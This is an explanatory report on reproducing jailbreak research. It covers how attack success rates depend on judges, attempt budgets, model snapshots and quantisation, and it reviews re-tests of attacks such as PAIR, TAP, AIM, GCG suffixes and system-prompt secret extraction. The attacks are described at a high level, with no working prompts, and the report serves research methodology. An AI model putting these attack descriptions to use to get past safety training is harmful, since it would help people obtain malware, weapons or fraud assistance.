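# Reproducibility failures in jailbreak research

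## What must stay the same for a jailbreak result to be reproduced?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to help with requests its developers trained it to refuse. These include requests for malware, weapons instructions and fraud. Researchers have published dozens of jailbreak techniques, partly to find weaknesses and partly to test whether new defences work. They usually summarise a technique with one number, its attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful test requests on which the attack succeeds.

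A paper may report an 80% attack success rate against a model, while a second team that follows the paper as closely as it can may get 72%, 30%, or zero. To tell which of these gaps matter, readers need to know what the experiment consists of, because changing almost any part of it can change the result.

### One request, followed through the experiment

A test set is a fixed list of harmful requests, such as one for help building a phishing website, which imitates a real site to collect passwords. Researchers write their own test set or borrow one. AdvBench, from 2023, is a common choice.

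A well-trained model will probably refuse the request if researchers send it unchanged, so most attacks change its wording first. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe this step as transforming a base request into a new one. Some attacks append a string of characters, some encode the text, and an attack called DeepInception wraps the request in layers of fiction. A few leave the wording alone and change the model's settings instead. Often a language model does the rewriting. In PAIR, for example, a helper model uses each refusal to revise the request while another model scores the progress. Researchers may also develop an attack on one model and try it on another, which they call a transfer attack.

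The rewritten request then goes to the target model, which here means the model under attack and whatever the provider runs around it, including filters and the system prompt (standing instructions that users normally do not see). The model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the decoding settings determine how the software picks one. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures, it draws at random and gives less probable tokens a better chance, so the same request may be refused on one try and answered on the next.

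The judge comes last and decides whether the response counts as a success. It can be a person, a simple rule (such as a search for refusal phrases) or another language model with written criteria. The judge compares the response with the original request, because a sensible answer to the disguised version is a success only if it helps the user with the phishing site.

Many automated judges give a score, and the researchers choose a threshold above which they count a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, had a model apply the criteria of StrongREJECT, a scoring scheme from 2024. The judge notes whether the response is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), and rates from 1 to 5 how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is. The published formula for the score is

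$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

and the threshold was 0.5. A response with two ratings of 3 gets exactly 0.5 and fails. One more point on either rating makes it a success.

### From verdicts to a percentage

The verdicts on all the requests go into an average. Many attacks may try more than once on each request, and the maximum number of tries is the attempt budget, K. Nguyen and colleagues write the ASR with up to K attempts as

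$$\mathrm{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\exists\, t \le K_i : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\big]$$

Here n is the number of requests in the test set, q_i is the original wording of request i, and y_it is the target model's response to request i on attempt t. The judge J returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. K_i is the number of attempts the attack made on request i. It is at most K and can be lower because many attacks stop at the first success. The bold **1** equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true, meaning at least one attempt succeeded, and 0 otherwise.

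Suppose there are three requests and K is 5. The attack succeeds on the first attempt at one request, succeeds on the fourth attempt at another, and fails all five attempts at the third. The ASR is 2 out of 3, or 67%, although only 2 of the 10 responses were successes. With a budget of one attempt per request, the same attack would have scored 33%. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name "attack success rate" is therefore misleading, because the figure measures the share of goals reached and doesn't show how many attacks that took. A larger budget can raise the ASR greatly. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each independent try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries.

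Chouldechova and colleagues treat the ASR as an estimate of the probability that an attack, under stated conditions, succeeds on a request from some wider population of harmful requests. To reproduce a result, a second experiment must estimate the same probability as the first.

 Two teams with different judges or different attempt budgets are measuring different things, and if their percentages agree, that is a coincidence.

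### What has to be on record

Small choices in the experimental setup can change the ASR substantially. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran GCG, an attack that searches automatically for a string of characters to append to the request, against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in six setups that a careful researcher might have chosen. The ASR ranged from 47% to 85%. Starting from a setup with an ASR of 77%, leaving out the system prompt lowered the ASR by 30 points. Storing the model's parameters at lower numerical precision lowered it by 6, and switching to another standard chat template, the markup that separates the user's text from the model's, raised it by 8.

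The table follows the minimum record that Nguyen and colleagues propose. It adds the access route and query dates, which matter when a provider can change the model.

| Stage | What to record |
|---|---|
| Requests | Full text, source and version of the list; how the researchers chose any subset |
| Attack | Code version and settings; helper models and their versions; what the attacker can see or change |
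| Target model | Exact model version; access route (the provider's own interface, a cloud reseller, a chat application); dates; system prompt; chat template; numerical precision |
| Decoding | Temperature and other sampling limits; maximum response length; random seed |
| Attempts | Budget per request; stopping rule; number of separate searches; failed calls and retries; every prompt and response in order |
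| Judge | Person, rule or model, with its version; instructions; decoding settings; score formula and threshold; which responses it assessed |
| Averaging | Whether the percentage counts requests or single responses; how categories of request are weighted |

A result's artifacts are the materials behind it, such as prompts, code, responses and verdicts. Complete sets are rare, and Nguyen and colleagues do not claim to have one even for their own study. The thesis their study draws on printed the judge's formula without the rescaling step, and they say the scoring code still needs checking. These details matter because using a different judge can move the same attack from the top of a ranking to the bottom.

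Outside researchers can keep the target model the same more reliably if they have their own copy. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, store its parameters (the numbers set by training) and run it years later. Outsiders can't save a copy of a closed model, because they can only send it requests through its provider's service.

A snapshot is a fixed version of a closed model with its own name, which often includes a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. An alias is a general name that the provider can point to a new version without the user changing anything. For example, OpenAI's *Models* lists an alias called Chat Latest for the latest Instant model in ChatGPT. A name without a date can be either an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot.

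The target model's responses can vary even when the snapshot is fixed. Anthropic keeps a snapshot's parameters constant but may change the safety classifiers and sampling logic around them. Serving can also be nondeterministic, so identical requests with identical settings can return different text.

### Reproduction and replication

To reproduce a published jailbreak result, researchers must keep the target model, requests and scoring the same, but they can use either the original code or a version rebuilt from the paper. Testing whether the claim also holds in a new setting, such as with a later model or another judge, is called replication.

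Older computing papers may use "reproduction" and "replication" the other way round. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, swapped its definitions in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) to match usage in other sciences. ACM's definition of reproduction is also stricter. The second team must use the original team's artifacts, and if it rewrites the code, ACM calls the work replication. The looser definition is more practical for jailbreaks because some papers come without usable code.

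In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a system in which AI agents turn jailbreak papers into runnable code. They ran each attack in a setting matched to its original paper, then ran the attacks on ten models with requests from AdvBench and GPT-4o as the only judge. Three of the attacks show how much results can differ between the two tests.

| Attack | Original target | ASR in the paper | ASR when reproduced | ASR on GPT-5.1 |
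|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | GPT-4o | 94% | 86% | 0% |
| DeepInception | GPT-4 | 41.6% | 42.0% | 0% |
| AIM | GPT-4 | 94% | 88% | 0% |

A reported rate of 94% on GPT-4o applies only to GPT-4o, so the failure of these attacks on a later model such as GPT-5.1 doesn't show that the original papers exaggerated. Evidence against the reported rate would have to come from the same version of GPT-4o, with the same requests and scoring. Fang and colleagues came reasonably close to those conditions and found rates near the published ones.

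Another attack, JAIL-CON-CIT, reached 94% on GPT-5.1 in the same test set-up, so the zeros are informative about the model and are not the result of a set-up in which nothing works. The comparison is not perfectly clean, because the matched runs of TAP and DeepInception used GPT-4 as judge, but a change of judge seems unlikely to explain three falls to exactly zero.

A failed replication counts against a paper's conclusion if the conclusion is worded broadly enough to cover the new model. If a paper concludes that its attack defeats safety-trained models in general, a later model on which the attack never works is a counterexample. A reader who wants to know whether an old attack is still dangerous needs the replication more than the reproduction.

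### How far two runs can differ by chance

Even if every item on the record matches, the two percentages may differ, because the test set is a small sample and decoding is usually partly random.

Say an attack succeeds on 40 of 50 requests, an ASR of 80%. The usual approximation for the 95% interval around a proportion is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

where p̂ is the observed share and n the number of requests. With p̂ = 0.8 and n = 50 the square root is 0.057, and 1.96 times that is 0.11. The interval therefore runs from about 69% to 91%. If a second team gets 36 successes out of 50, or 72%, those two totals are no evidence that the reproduction failed.

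The second run also has sampling error, so chance alone could produce a gap of more than 11 points. Two runs on separate samples of 50 requests have to differ by roughly 17 points before chance becomes an implausible explanation. If the first result is 80%, the second would have to be about 62% or lower.

A test set of 50 requests is ordinary in jailbreak research. Beyer and colleagues cite evaluations with 40, 50, 100 and 159 requests, and calculate that 75 successes out of 150 give a confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. Commonly used safety test sets contain between 100 and 500 requests. Even with 500, an attack success rate of 80% has a margin of error of about ±3.5 percentage points. Few papers report a margin of error.

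This arithmetic treats the requests as a random sample from a larger population. A reproduction normally reuses the same 50 requests, which can remove some of the variation, depending on the requests. If each has an 80% chance of success on every run, the full 11 points remain. If 40 always succeed and 10 always fail, a faithful second run will give exactly 80% again, and a result of 72% would mean that something had changed.

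The totals cannot distinguish these cases, but a list of which requests succeeded in each run can help. It is even better if the original team repeats the whole experiment several times and publishes the spread of results. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* uses a separate term, repeatability, for a researcher's ability to obtain their own result again. Nguyen and colleagues recommend both measures and warn that many responses within one run do not replace repeating the whole procedure. They did not repeat their own runs, so they do not claim that the differences they report are statistically significant.

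## How often do published results fail when others repeat them?

No published study appears to give a failure rate for the jailbreak literature as a whole. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, the largest set of reproductions, Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 attacks from 26 papers. Twenty-four came within 10 percentage points of the published attack success rate, and the other six differed by more. Two re-tests from 2024 were less favorable to the original papers, but one did not measure attack success rate, and the other tested attacks on models that the original paper had not covered.

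### Thirty attacks rebuilt by AI agents

Three AI agents work together to rebuild each attack. The first reads the paper, including the appendices, and writes a plan with the algorithm, the prompts and the default settings. The second writes code from the plan. The third compares the code with the plan line by line and returns it for correction until nothing is missing or the agents run out of rounds. The agents could also consult the original authors' code for 22 of the attacks, but had only the paper for the other eight.

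Fang and colleagues then ran each attack in one setting from its paper. If the paper reported several, they took the most recent GPT model in its main table of results. The target was GPT-4o for 19 attacks, GPT-4 for nine, and GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for one each, so every target was a closed model. They used the paper's requests and attack settings and, where they could, its judge. For each attack they calculated

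$$\Delta = \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{rebuilt}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{published}}$$

These gaps averaged +0.26 points and ranged from −16 to +20. Ignoring the sign, the average gap was 5.7 points.

Three of the printed gaps between published and rebuilt success rates do not match the rates themselves. QueryAttack went from 82.2% to 84.0%, a gap of +1.8 points rather than +1.2. The gap should be −4.2 instead of −2.2 for RTS-Attack, and −9.5 instead of −6.3 for TrojFill. With these corrections, the mean gap is still +0.26 points and the mean absolute gap rises to 5.9. Fourteen rebuilt attacks scored above their published rates, fourteen scored below and two matched exactly.

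Fang and colleagues cite the mean gap more often than any other figure, but it is a poor measure of how close a typical reproduction came, because misses in opposite directions cancel out. Two attacks that missed by +20 and −20 points would have a mean gap of zero. Some cancelling did happen in their results. The eight attacks rebuilt from the paper alone came out 4.5 points too low on average, and the 22 with code came out 2.0 points too high.

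The mean absolute gap is more useful, but it needs a baseline. The published rates in this set are mostly high, averaging 84%. Guessing 84% for every attack, without running any experiments, would miss the published rates by about 12 points on average. The rebuilt attacks' rates differed from the published ones by about half as much.

Of the 30 gaps, 18 were 5 points or less, six were between 5 and 10, and six were above 10. In a summary for general readers, Fang and colleagues describe the rebuilt attacks as "usually matching" the published rates. That is fair if a match means within 10 points, and only just true if it means within 5.

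### The six large misses

In four of the six large misses, the rebuilt attack did better than the original. The last two columns of the table show how large a gap chance could plausibly produce, under two assumptions explained below.

| Attack | Published ASR | Rebuilt ASR | Gap | Chance margin if both runs had 50 requests | Chance margin if the published rate is exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
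| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 88.0% | +20.0 | ±15.8 | ±12.9 |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 64.4% | +16.4 | ±19.2 | ±13.8 |
| JailExpert | 76.0% | 90.0% | +14.0 | ±14.5 | ±11.8 |
| ReNeLLM | 58.9% | 72.4% | +13.5 | ±18.4 | ±13.6 |
| SCP | 91.8% | 80.0% | −11.8 | ±13.4 | ±7.6 |
| ISA | 72.0% | 56.0% | −16.0 | ±18.6 | ±12.4 |

The number of failures depends on the purpose of the reproduction. All six of these attacks, out of 30, count as failures if the purpose is to test whether a paper and its code are enough to get the same number again. If the purpose is to check whether papers exaggerate, only SCP and ISA count, because the other four came out higher than the published results.

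SATA-MLM, an attack that hides key words of the request and has the model work them out, is an example of the second problem. Fang and colleagues attribute the extra 20 points to better retries and a more consistent choice of the hidden word, which meant fewer attempts broke down or were refused early. If they are right, they built a stronger attack than the one in the paper, and nobody has yet reproduced the published 68%.

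ISA, which rewords the request, fell short of its published result even though the rebuilt version followed the original code. The suspected causes are details around the attack, such as message formatting and the default limit on response length. Fang and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

### How much of the gap is chance?

Answering this requires the number of requests in each run, which Fang and colleagues do not give for the matched runs. Some of those runs may have used 50 requests. Any share of 50 is an even whole percentage, as are 16 of the 23 rebuilt rates on AdvBench, and an example command on the project's software page also uses 50 requests.

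Most of the other AdvBench rates would fit 50 requests with a few left out. The coding agent's instructions exclude a request from the ASR when a call to a model fails. PUZZLED's 79.2% could be 38 successes out of 48. The remaining seven attacks used JailbreakBench, which has 100 requests, but five of their rates cannot come from 100 requests. A rate of 78.1% could be 25 out of 32 or 75 out of 96.

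Fifty requests per run is therefore a reasonable guess. For two independent runs with success rates p₁ and p₂ and with n₁ and n₂ requests, the 95% margin for the difference is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

The fifth column of the table applies this margin, assuming 50 requests in each run. Only SATA-MLM's gap is outside its margin, and JailExpert's is just inside. The 24 smaller gaps are all within theirs. With 30 comparisons at the 95% level, one or two should fall outside by chance, so under this assumption the individual gaps give little evidence that any reproduction failed.

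Some of the original tests were probably larger, as AdvBench has 520 requests. The last column assumes, as an extreme case, that the published rate has no sampling error and only the rebuilt run varies. Five of the six gaps are then too large to be due to chance, and ReNeLLM's is borderline. Chance also becomes a doubtful explanation of the 8 to 9.5 point gaps for TAP, MAJIC and TrojFill, because results vary little when the true rate is near 95%.

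Across all 30 attacks, the observed mean absolute gap is 5.9 points. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 5.0 points if every comparison were between two fresh samples of 50 requests, or about 3.5 if only the rebuilt runs varied. Sampling error could therefore account for more than half of the observed gap, and perhaps most of it. Its share would be smaller if the rebuilt runs reused the original requests, since an attack tends to succeed on the same ones each time.

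The mean gap is also uncertain, because the 30 gaps have a standard deviation of about 8 points, which puts the 95% interval for the mean at roughly −3 to +3 points. The data are therefore consistent both with no bias in the literature and with an average overstatement of 2 points. An average overstatement of 10 points is very unlikely for papers like these, unless the way the reproductions were made itself reduced the gaps.

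### A repair step for low scores only

The procedure closed part of the gap. Whenever a rebuilt attack scored more than 10 points below the published rate, another agent looked for the differences that caused the shortfall and patched the code. Fang and colleagues then ran the attack again and kept the patched version if its score was no lower than before. Six attacks went through this step. High scores did not trigger it, although four attacks ended more than 10 points above the published rate.

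Before the repair, the six repaired attacks were on average 16.2 points too low. If that figure replaced their final results, the mean gap over all 30 attacks would have been about −1.8 and the mean absolute gap about 7.5. Ten attacks would have missed by more than 10 points. The repair brought four of them (Past-Tense, AIR, TRIAL and TrojFill) within 10 points, leaving six that still miss by more.

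The repair is reasonable because code written by an agent from a paper will contain mistakes, and a mistake usually makes an attack weaker. A low score may therefore reflect errors in the new code more than problems with the paper. A human team that got 60% where a paper reports 90% would also look for a bug before announcing that the paper was wrong.

But if a team looks for bugs only when its result is too low, the result will tend to move towards the published number or past it, whatever the true rate is. The repair agent has instructions to explain why the score "may be lower than the paper". A blind reproduction, in which those who write and correct the code don't know the published rate, would be better evidence. So would a reproduction that sends large misses in both directions to repair.

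The choice of agent also had a large effect. In a separate test, Fang and colleagues replaced the model that writes the plan. The rebuilt version of GTA, an attack that works through a long conversation, fell from 100% to 46%, even though the same paper and original code were available. If a less capable team had published only the 46%, readers could have mistaken the team's poor plan for a failure of the original result.

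### When the right percentage comes from the wrong code

ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and places it inside another task, has a published attack success rate of 58.9%. Fang and colleagues' full system of agents produced a version that scored 72.4%. When they removed the planning agent to measure its contribution, the system produced a version that scored 58.0%. This cruder version came closer to the published rate, but nobody would argue that it was the more faithful one. A matching score therefore doesn't show that a reproduction is faithful, since different programs can produce the same percentage and a faithful reproduction may miss the published rate.

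Published success rates are especially easy to match when they are high, and half of the 30 are 90% or higher. The rebuilt attacks succeeded against GPT-4o, the most common target, 74.5% of the time on average when they all ran in one standard setting. A rebuilt attack that is only roughly right has a good chance of scoring 85% or 90% on a model this easy to attack, and will then look like a successful reproduction.

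For this reason, Fang and colleagues also checked some attacks directly. For Past-Tense, which rewords a request and tries again after each failure, they compared the old and new code on three requests. Both versions succeeded on the same two and used up all 20 attempts on the third. For QueryAttack, all 50 prompts they checked had the intended structure. They also compared the new code for four attacks with the original code on eight criteria. All four passed, scoring 12 to 16 out of 16. ReNeLLM lost a point because the new code keeps the temperature at 0.5, while the original draws a new value for each call.

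These checks cover six attacks at most (ReNeLLM was among the four), and Fang and colleagues call them spot checks that do not prove the fidelity of all 30. For the other attacks, the main evidence is the automated comparison with the plan and the success rate.

### Which papers and models the 30 attacks represent

Fang and colleagues considered only papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench. They also left out attacks that use images and attacks that need access to a model's internal calculations, such as GCG. The excluded papers may be harder to reproduce, since a second team would also have to obtain any unusual or private set of requests they used. There is also no count of papers that the agents tried and could not turn into working code, so a rate of complete failures cannot be calculated from the 30 attacks.

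The sample is also recent and small. Eighteen of the attacks date from 2025, when most of the target models were still easy to access. For comparison, Fang and colleagues cite a collection of 258 jailbreak papers from 2022 to 2024.

The reproduction also replaced the human judges used in three of the original papers (AIM, TRIAL and HILL) with GPT-4o. The gaps for these attacks were −6.0, +2.0 and −4.2 points. None is large, but two errors could have cancelled out, for example if the rebuilt attack was weaker and the new judge more lenient.

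It is even less certain which models were tested. The results list GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no snapshot dates. The original PAIR paper is from 2023 and the reproduction came more than two years later, so "GPT-4" may refer to two different versions. This report's definition of a reproduction requires the same target model, which outsiders cannot confirm for these 30 attacks. A gap between the original and reproduced results might come from a change in the model. Close agreement suggests that any change had little effect on that attack, or that something else offset it.

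### A re-scoring of 37 attacks in 2024

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) had earlier reported much less favourable results in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They ran 37 jailbreak methods on 313 harmful requests against GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1 70B Instruct. The scores were "usually substantially lower" than those in the papers that introduced the methods. On GPT-4o, only two methods averaged more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

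The StrongREJECT score rates how specific and convincing a response is, and it is not an attack success rate (ASR). Suppose an attack prevents every refusal, but the answers are vague and get 2 out of 5 on both ratings. A judge that looks only for refusals would give an ASR of 100%. For the same responses, the average StrongREJECT score would be 0.25, and the ASR with a threshold of 0.5 would be zero.

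Souly and colleagues compared their StrongREJECT judge and older judges with five people's ratings of 1,361 responses. A search for refusal phrases, which several jailbreak papers had used as their judge, scored the responses 0.48 higher on average than the people did, while StrongREJECT scored them only 0.01 higher. Much of the difference from the published results could therefore come from counting answers with no useful content as successes.

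Two further experiments suggest that the answers were so often empty because an attack can damage a model's answer while overcoming its refusal. Souly and colleagues gave the altered requests to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, so that any loss of quality had to come from the attack. The methods that had been best at preventing refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. GPT-4o also tended to score lower on 171 harmless multiple-choice questions when they were disguised with the more effective methods.

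Souly and colleagues conclude that substantial exaggeration is "perhaps more common than not", based on this evidence and on cases such as a reported 43% success rate for translating requests into Scots Gaelic. Their experiment is too indirect to show how often results are exaggerated, because they changed the requests, the measure of success and often the target model. They also did not present the old and new results for each attack side by side. Two versions of GCG, for example, worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o or Llama-3.1 70B, and Souly and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the newer models against such attacks. In that case, the low scores would not show whether the original figures were correct.

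Their results are also consistent with those of *Jailbreak Foundry*. Fang and colleagues kept each paper's definition of success wherever possible, so if the original study used a lenient judge, the reproduction usually did too. If a paper reports a 90% success rate because its judge accepts useless answers, a faithful reproduction should also give about 90%. Such a result is reproducible, but it overstates how much help an attacker would get.

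Despite the 2024 scores, the models were still vulnerable to an attacker who could try many methods, since only one had to work. When Souly and colleagues took the most successful of the 37 methods for each request, the average score was 0.95 or higher on all three models.

### A suffix attack that did not transfer to most models

*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) re-tested a well-known claim. The 2023 paper that introduced GCG had reported that a suffix (the string of characters appended to a request) found on one model would often work on others. If this held in general, an attacker could find a suffix on a small open-weight model and use it against almost any commercial one.

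Meade and colleagues used the three groups of source models that had produced transferable suffixes in the 2023 paper. They searched for three suffixes on each group, using 25 requests, and tried them on 13 open-weight models. For each model, they compared the ASR with and without the suffix to exclude successes that would have happened anyway.

Some suffixes transferred, for example to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. On three other models (versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling), the mean gain was zero. Developers had trained all three by preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse responses. The test used the same 25 requests as the search for suffixes, which favoured the attack.

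The search was unreliable on models of this kind even without transfer. Suffixes that Meade and colleagues found directly on Llama2-13B-Chat raised its ASR by only 4 percentage points on average. They also ran three searches on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 together, and two of the three suffixes produced no harmful response from either model. A paper that reports only its best search could make the same method look much more effective.

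These results do not show that the 2023 measurements were wrong, and Meade and colleagues say explicitly that their results do not contradict them. They reproduced some of the original findings, including transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the general conclusion about transfer did not hold when they tried more models. They also used more varied requests and judged responses with a model called Llama Guard instead of searching for refusal phrases, so the new models are not the only difference between the two studies. Even so, the poor transfer to all three model families (Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling) is strong evidence against universal transfer.

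Meade and colleagues found little transfer to GPT-4, in contrast to GPT-3.5 Turbo. They give this result little weight because OpenAI could have patched the model against such suffixes without announcing it, and outsiders do not know which filters and system prompts are used with it. The low transfer could mean that the original rate was too high or that GPT-4 had changed since the original test.

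## What happens when the tested model is changed or withdrawn?

Meade and colleagues' doubt about GPT-4 applies to every re-test of a closed model, because the provider can change the model or anything around it without telling outsiders.

### Four ways a target can change

A provider can point a model alias to a new version, so a researcher who tests the alias in March and again in June may have tested two models under one name. If the service returns a dated version name with each response, the researcher can find the switch in saved logs. Otherwise, the researcher has to rely on the provider's announcements or infer the change from the responses.

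The provider can also leave the model alone and change the filters or hidden instructions around it. Recording the snapshot doesn't protect against this. A Claude snapshot, for example, fixes only the model's parameters. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* defines a "legacy" model as one that will no longer receive updates, which suggests newer models may receive some. An outsider may notice that an attack has stopped working, but usually can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the request.

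A service reroutes a request when it passes it to a different model from the one the user named. If the service does this with every request, tests that identify a model from its answers can often detect the rerouting. But a service could reroute only the requests that a filter flags as dangerous. Ordinary test questions would still reach the named model, while the harmful requests in a jailbreak test set would go to the substitute.

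A shutdown is easy to notice because requests to the model fail, and it ends all testing by outsiders. But some retirements work like a moved alias, sending the same requests to a newer model. According to *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, an independent tracker, Microsoft scheduled standard deployments of GPT-4o on its Azure cloud service to retire on March 31, 2026, with automatic upgrades from March 9. A researcher with such a deployment might never have seen an error, because the same code would have kept working.

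### How much two versions can differ

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They asked each version 100 sensitive questions, once on their own and once inside AIM, a widely shared jailbreak that asks the model to play an amoral chatbot. They then labelled by hand whether each response answered the question directly.

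| Model and form of the question | Answered, March 2023 | Answered, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4, AIM | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, plain | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, AIM | 100% | 96% |

GPT-4's rate under AIM fell by 47 points. With 100 questions per version, chance could plausibly produce a gap of about 12 points between rates like these. GPT-3.5's fall from 100% to 96% could easily be due to chance.

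Chen and colleagues think OpenAI probably gave GPT-4 a stronger safety layer in June. In their other tests, the June version was also worse at following instructions. When they told GPT-4 not to say "sorry" or refer to itself as an AI model, it complied on 74% of the sensitive questions in March and 19% in June. Following instructions less well may also have made the model harder to attack with AIM, which works by giving it a role to play. The AIM experiment can't separate this effect from that of a stronger safety layer.

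Both versions were named snapshots that OpenAI offered at the same time, so anyone who had recorded the March snapshot's name could have kept testing it in June. The figures therefore show how large a change an alias can hide, but they are not evidence that OpenAI secretly altered a snapshot.

The difference between the March and June versions of GPT-4 also makes the reproduction of AIM in *Jailbreak Foundry* harder to interpret, because Fang and colleagues listed its target only as GPT-4. The rebuilt attack succeeded 88% of the time, which is much closer to the March rate than to the June rate. But the requests and the judge were also different, so we can't tell from that rate which version they tested.

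Jailbreak success on GPT-3.5 also fell sharply later in 2023. Jailbreak prompts that users had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites succeeded 68.5% of the time on its March snapshot, 67.1% on its June snapshot and 10.3% on its November snapshot. These averages cover 55 prompts, each tried five times on each of 390 questions. Without a jailbreak, all three snapshots answered about 41% of the questions, many of which concerned topics such as legal advice and political lobbying. The November snapshot was therefore no more cautious about the questions themselves than the earlier two.

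The November snapshot still refused when the failed prompts contained a harmless question, such as the sum of 1 and 1. The wording of the jailbreaks therefore seems to have triggered the refusals. Paraphrased versions of the prompts did better, with average success rates between 27% and 39%, which fits that explanation. The responses don't show whether the refusals came from the model's training or from a separate filter.

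A later version can also be easier to attack. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) tested ten snapshots of four OpenAI models in July 2025. They put a secret key in each model's system prompt and told the model to keep it confidential. They then made about 1,000 attempts to extract the key from each snapshot, using 16 types of attack. The last column of the table gives the 95% margin for the difference between two independent runs of 1,000 attempts.

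| Model | ASR by snapshot, oldest first | Largest gap (points) | Chance margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.63%, 16.11% | 11.5 | ±2.6 |
| GPT-4 | 9.56%, 8.05% | 1.5 | ±2.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.81%, 2.13%, 2.31% | 0.5 | ±1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 1.01%, 0.10%, 0.20% | 0.9 | Too few successes for this formula |

Only the GPT-3.5 Turbo gap is clearly larger than chance would produce. Evertz and colleagues describe the differences for the other models as smaller but still notable, yet those for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo are well within the margin of error. GPT-4o's oldest snapshot revealed the key about ten times, and the two later ones revealed it once and twice. If two snapshots were equally vulnerable, a split at least as uneven as ten to one would occur about 1% of the time, and one at least as uneven as ten to two about 4%. Because there are eight pairs of snapshots to compare, these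 splits are weak evidence of a real difference.

The shared jailbreak prompts no longer worked on the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The January 2024 snapshot was less resistant than the November one, at least on the secret-key test.

Success on the test is unambiguous, since the key either appears in the response or doesn't. But keeping the key secret depends on how well a model obeys its system prompt, while refusing a harmful request, such as one for help with malware, depends more on its safety training. A new version could improve at one and get worse at the other, so the 11-point gap may be a poor guide to how much a jailbreak's success rate would change.

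### How often papers leave the version out

Differences between snapshots would matter less if papers always named the snapshot. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 53 (74%) described none of their models sufficiently, and nine more described only some of them sufficiently. None of these 62 papers discussed the problem.

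For a model on a provider's service, reviewers looked for the exact snapshot and whether the researchers had used the API or the website. For a model the researchers ran themselves, they looked for the exact revision of the files and the numerical precision. A single missing item counted against a paper, unless only one version had existed at the time. Two reviewers assessed each paper, and their agreement on this point was good (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

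Some of the 53 papers may therefore lack only a detail that made little difference. Only about half of the 72 papers were about attacks on language models or about model safety. The rest used models for tasks such as finding bugs in software, and Evertz and colleagues do not report how many of the 53 are in each group. The 74% is best read as a figure for security research with language models, including jailbreak research.

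To test how much a vague model name matters, they rebuilt a published detector of hateful posts whose paper had named its model only as GPT-4, and ran it with three models from the GPT-4 family. Accuracy ranged from 77% to 89%, and the share of hateful posts that the detector caught ranged from 41% to 82%. The choice of models overstates the ambiguity a little, because one was GPT-4.1, which has its own name, and their own list puts another under GPT-4 Turbo. Still, jailbreak researchers use models as judges in much the same way, so an unspecified judge version could change the attack success rate even if the target model stayed the same.

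### Downloaded models come in versions too

A saved copy of an open-weight model doesn't change, but researchers may have many versions to choose from. People often run versions compressed by quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits, saving memory but losing some precision. Evertz and colleagues ran the secret-key test on three Llama models at several levels of compression. They used files from both Ollama and TheBloke for two of the models, and from Ollama alone for the third.

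| Model and source | 2-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit | Not quantised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 69.52% | 15.49% | 14.29% | 18.21% |
| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 67.35% | 58.16% | 63.27% | 19.39% |
| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 1.61% | 4.02% | 5.73% | 6.14% |
| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 13.88% | 29.59% | 6.64% | 11.22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 32.33% | 16.87% | 10.04% | 21.18% |

Evertz and colleagues conclude that strongly compressed models appear more vulnerable. That is true of CodeLlama and Llama 3.1 at 2 bits, but Llama 2 from Ollama had its lowest attack success rate at that level. One possible reason is that a badly degraded model can no longer repeat the key correctly, which would count as resistance in this test. Moderate compression had no consistent effect either. At 8 bits, Llama 3.1's rate was less than half the uncompressed model's.

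The source of the files mattered as much as the number of bits. The two uncompressed versions of CodeLlama had almost the same ASR, 18% and 19%. At 8 bits, the Ollama version stayed near that level, while TheBloke's rose to 63%. Readers of a paper that reported "CodeLlama 7B, 8-bit" could not tell which version was tested, even though the ASRs of the two differ by 49 points.

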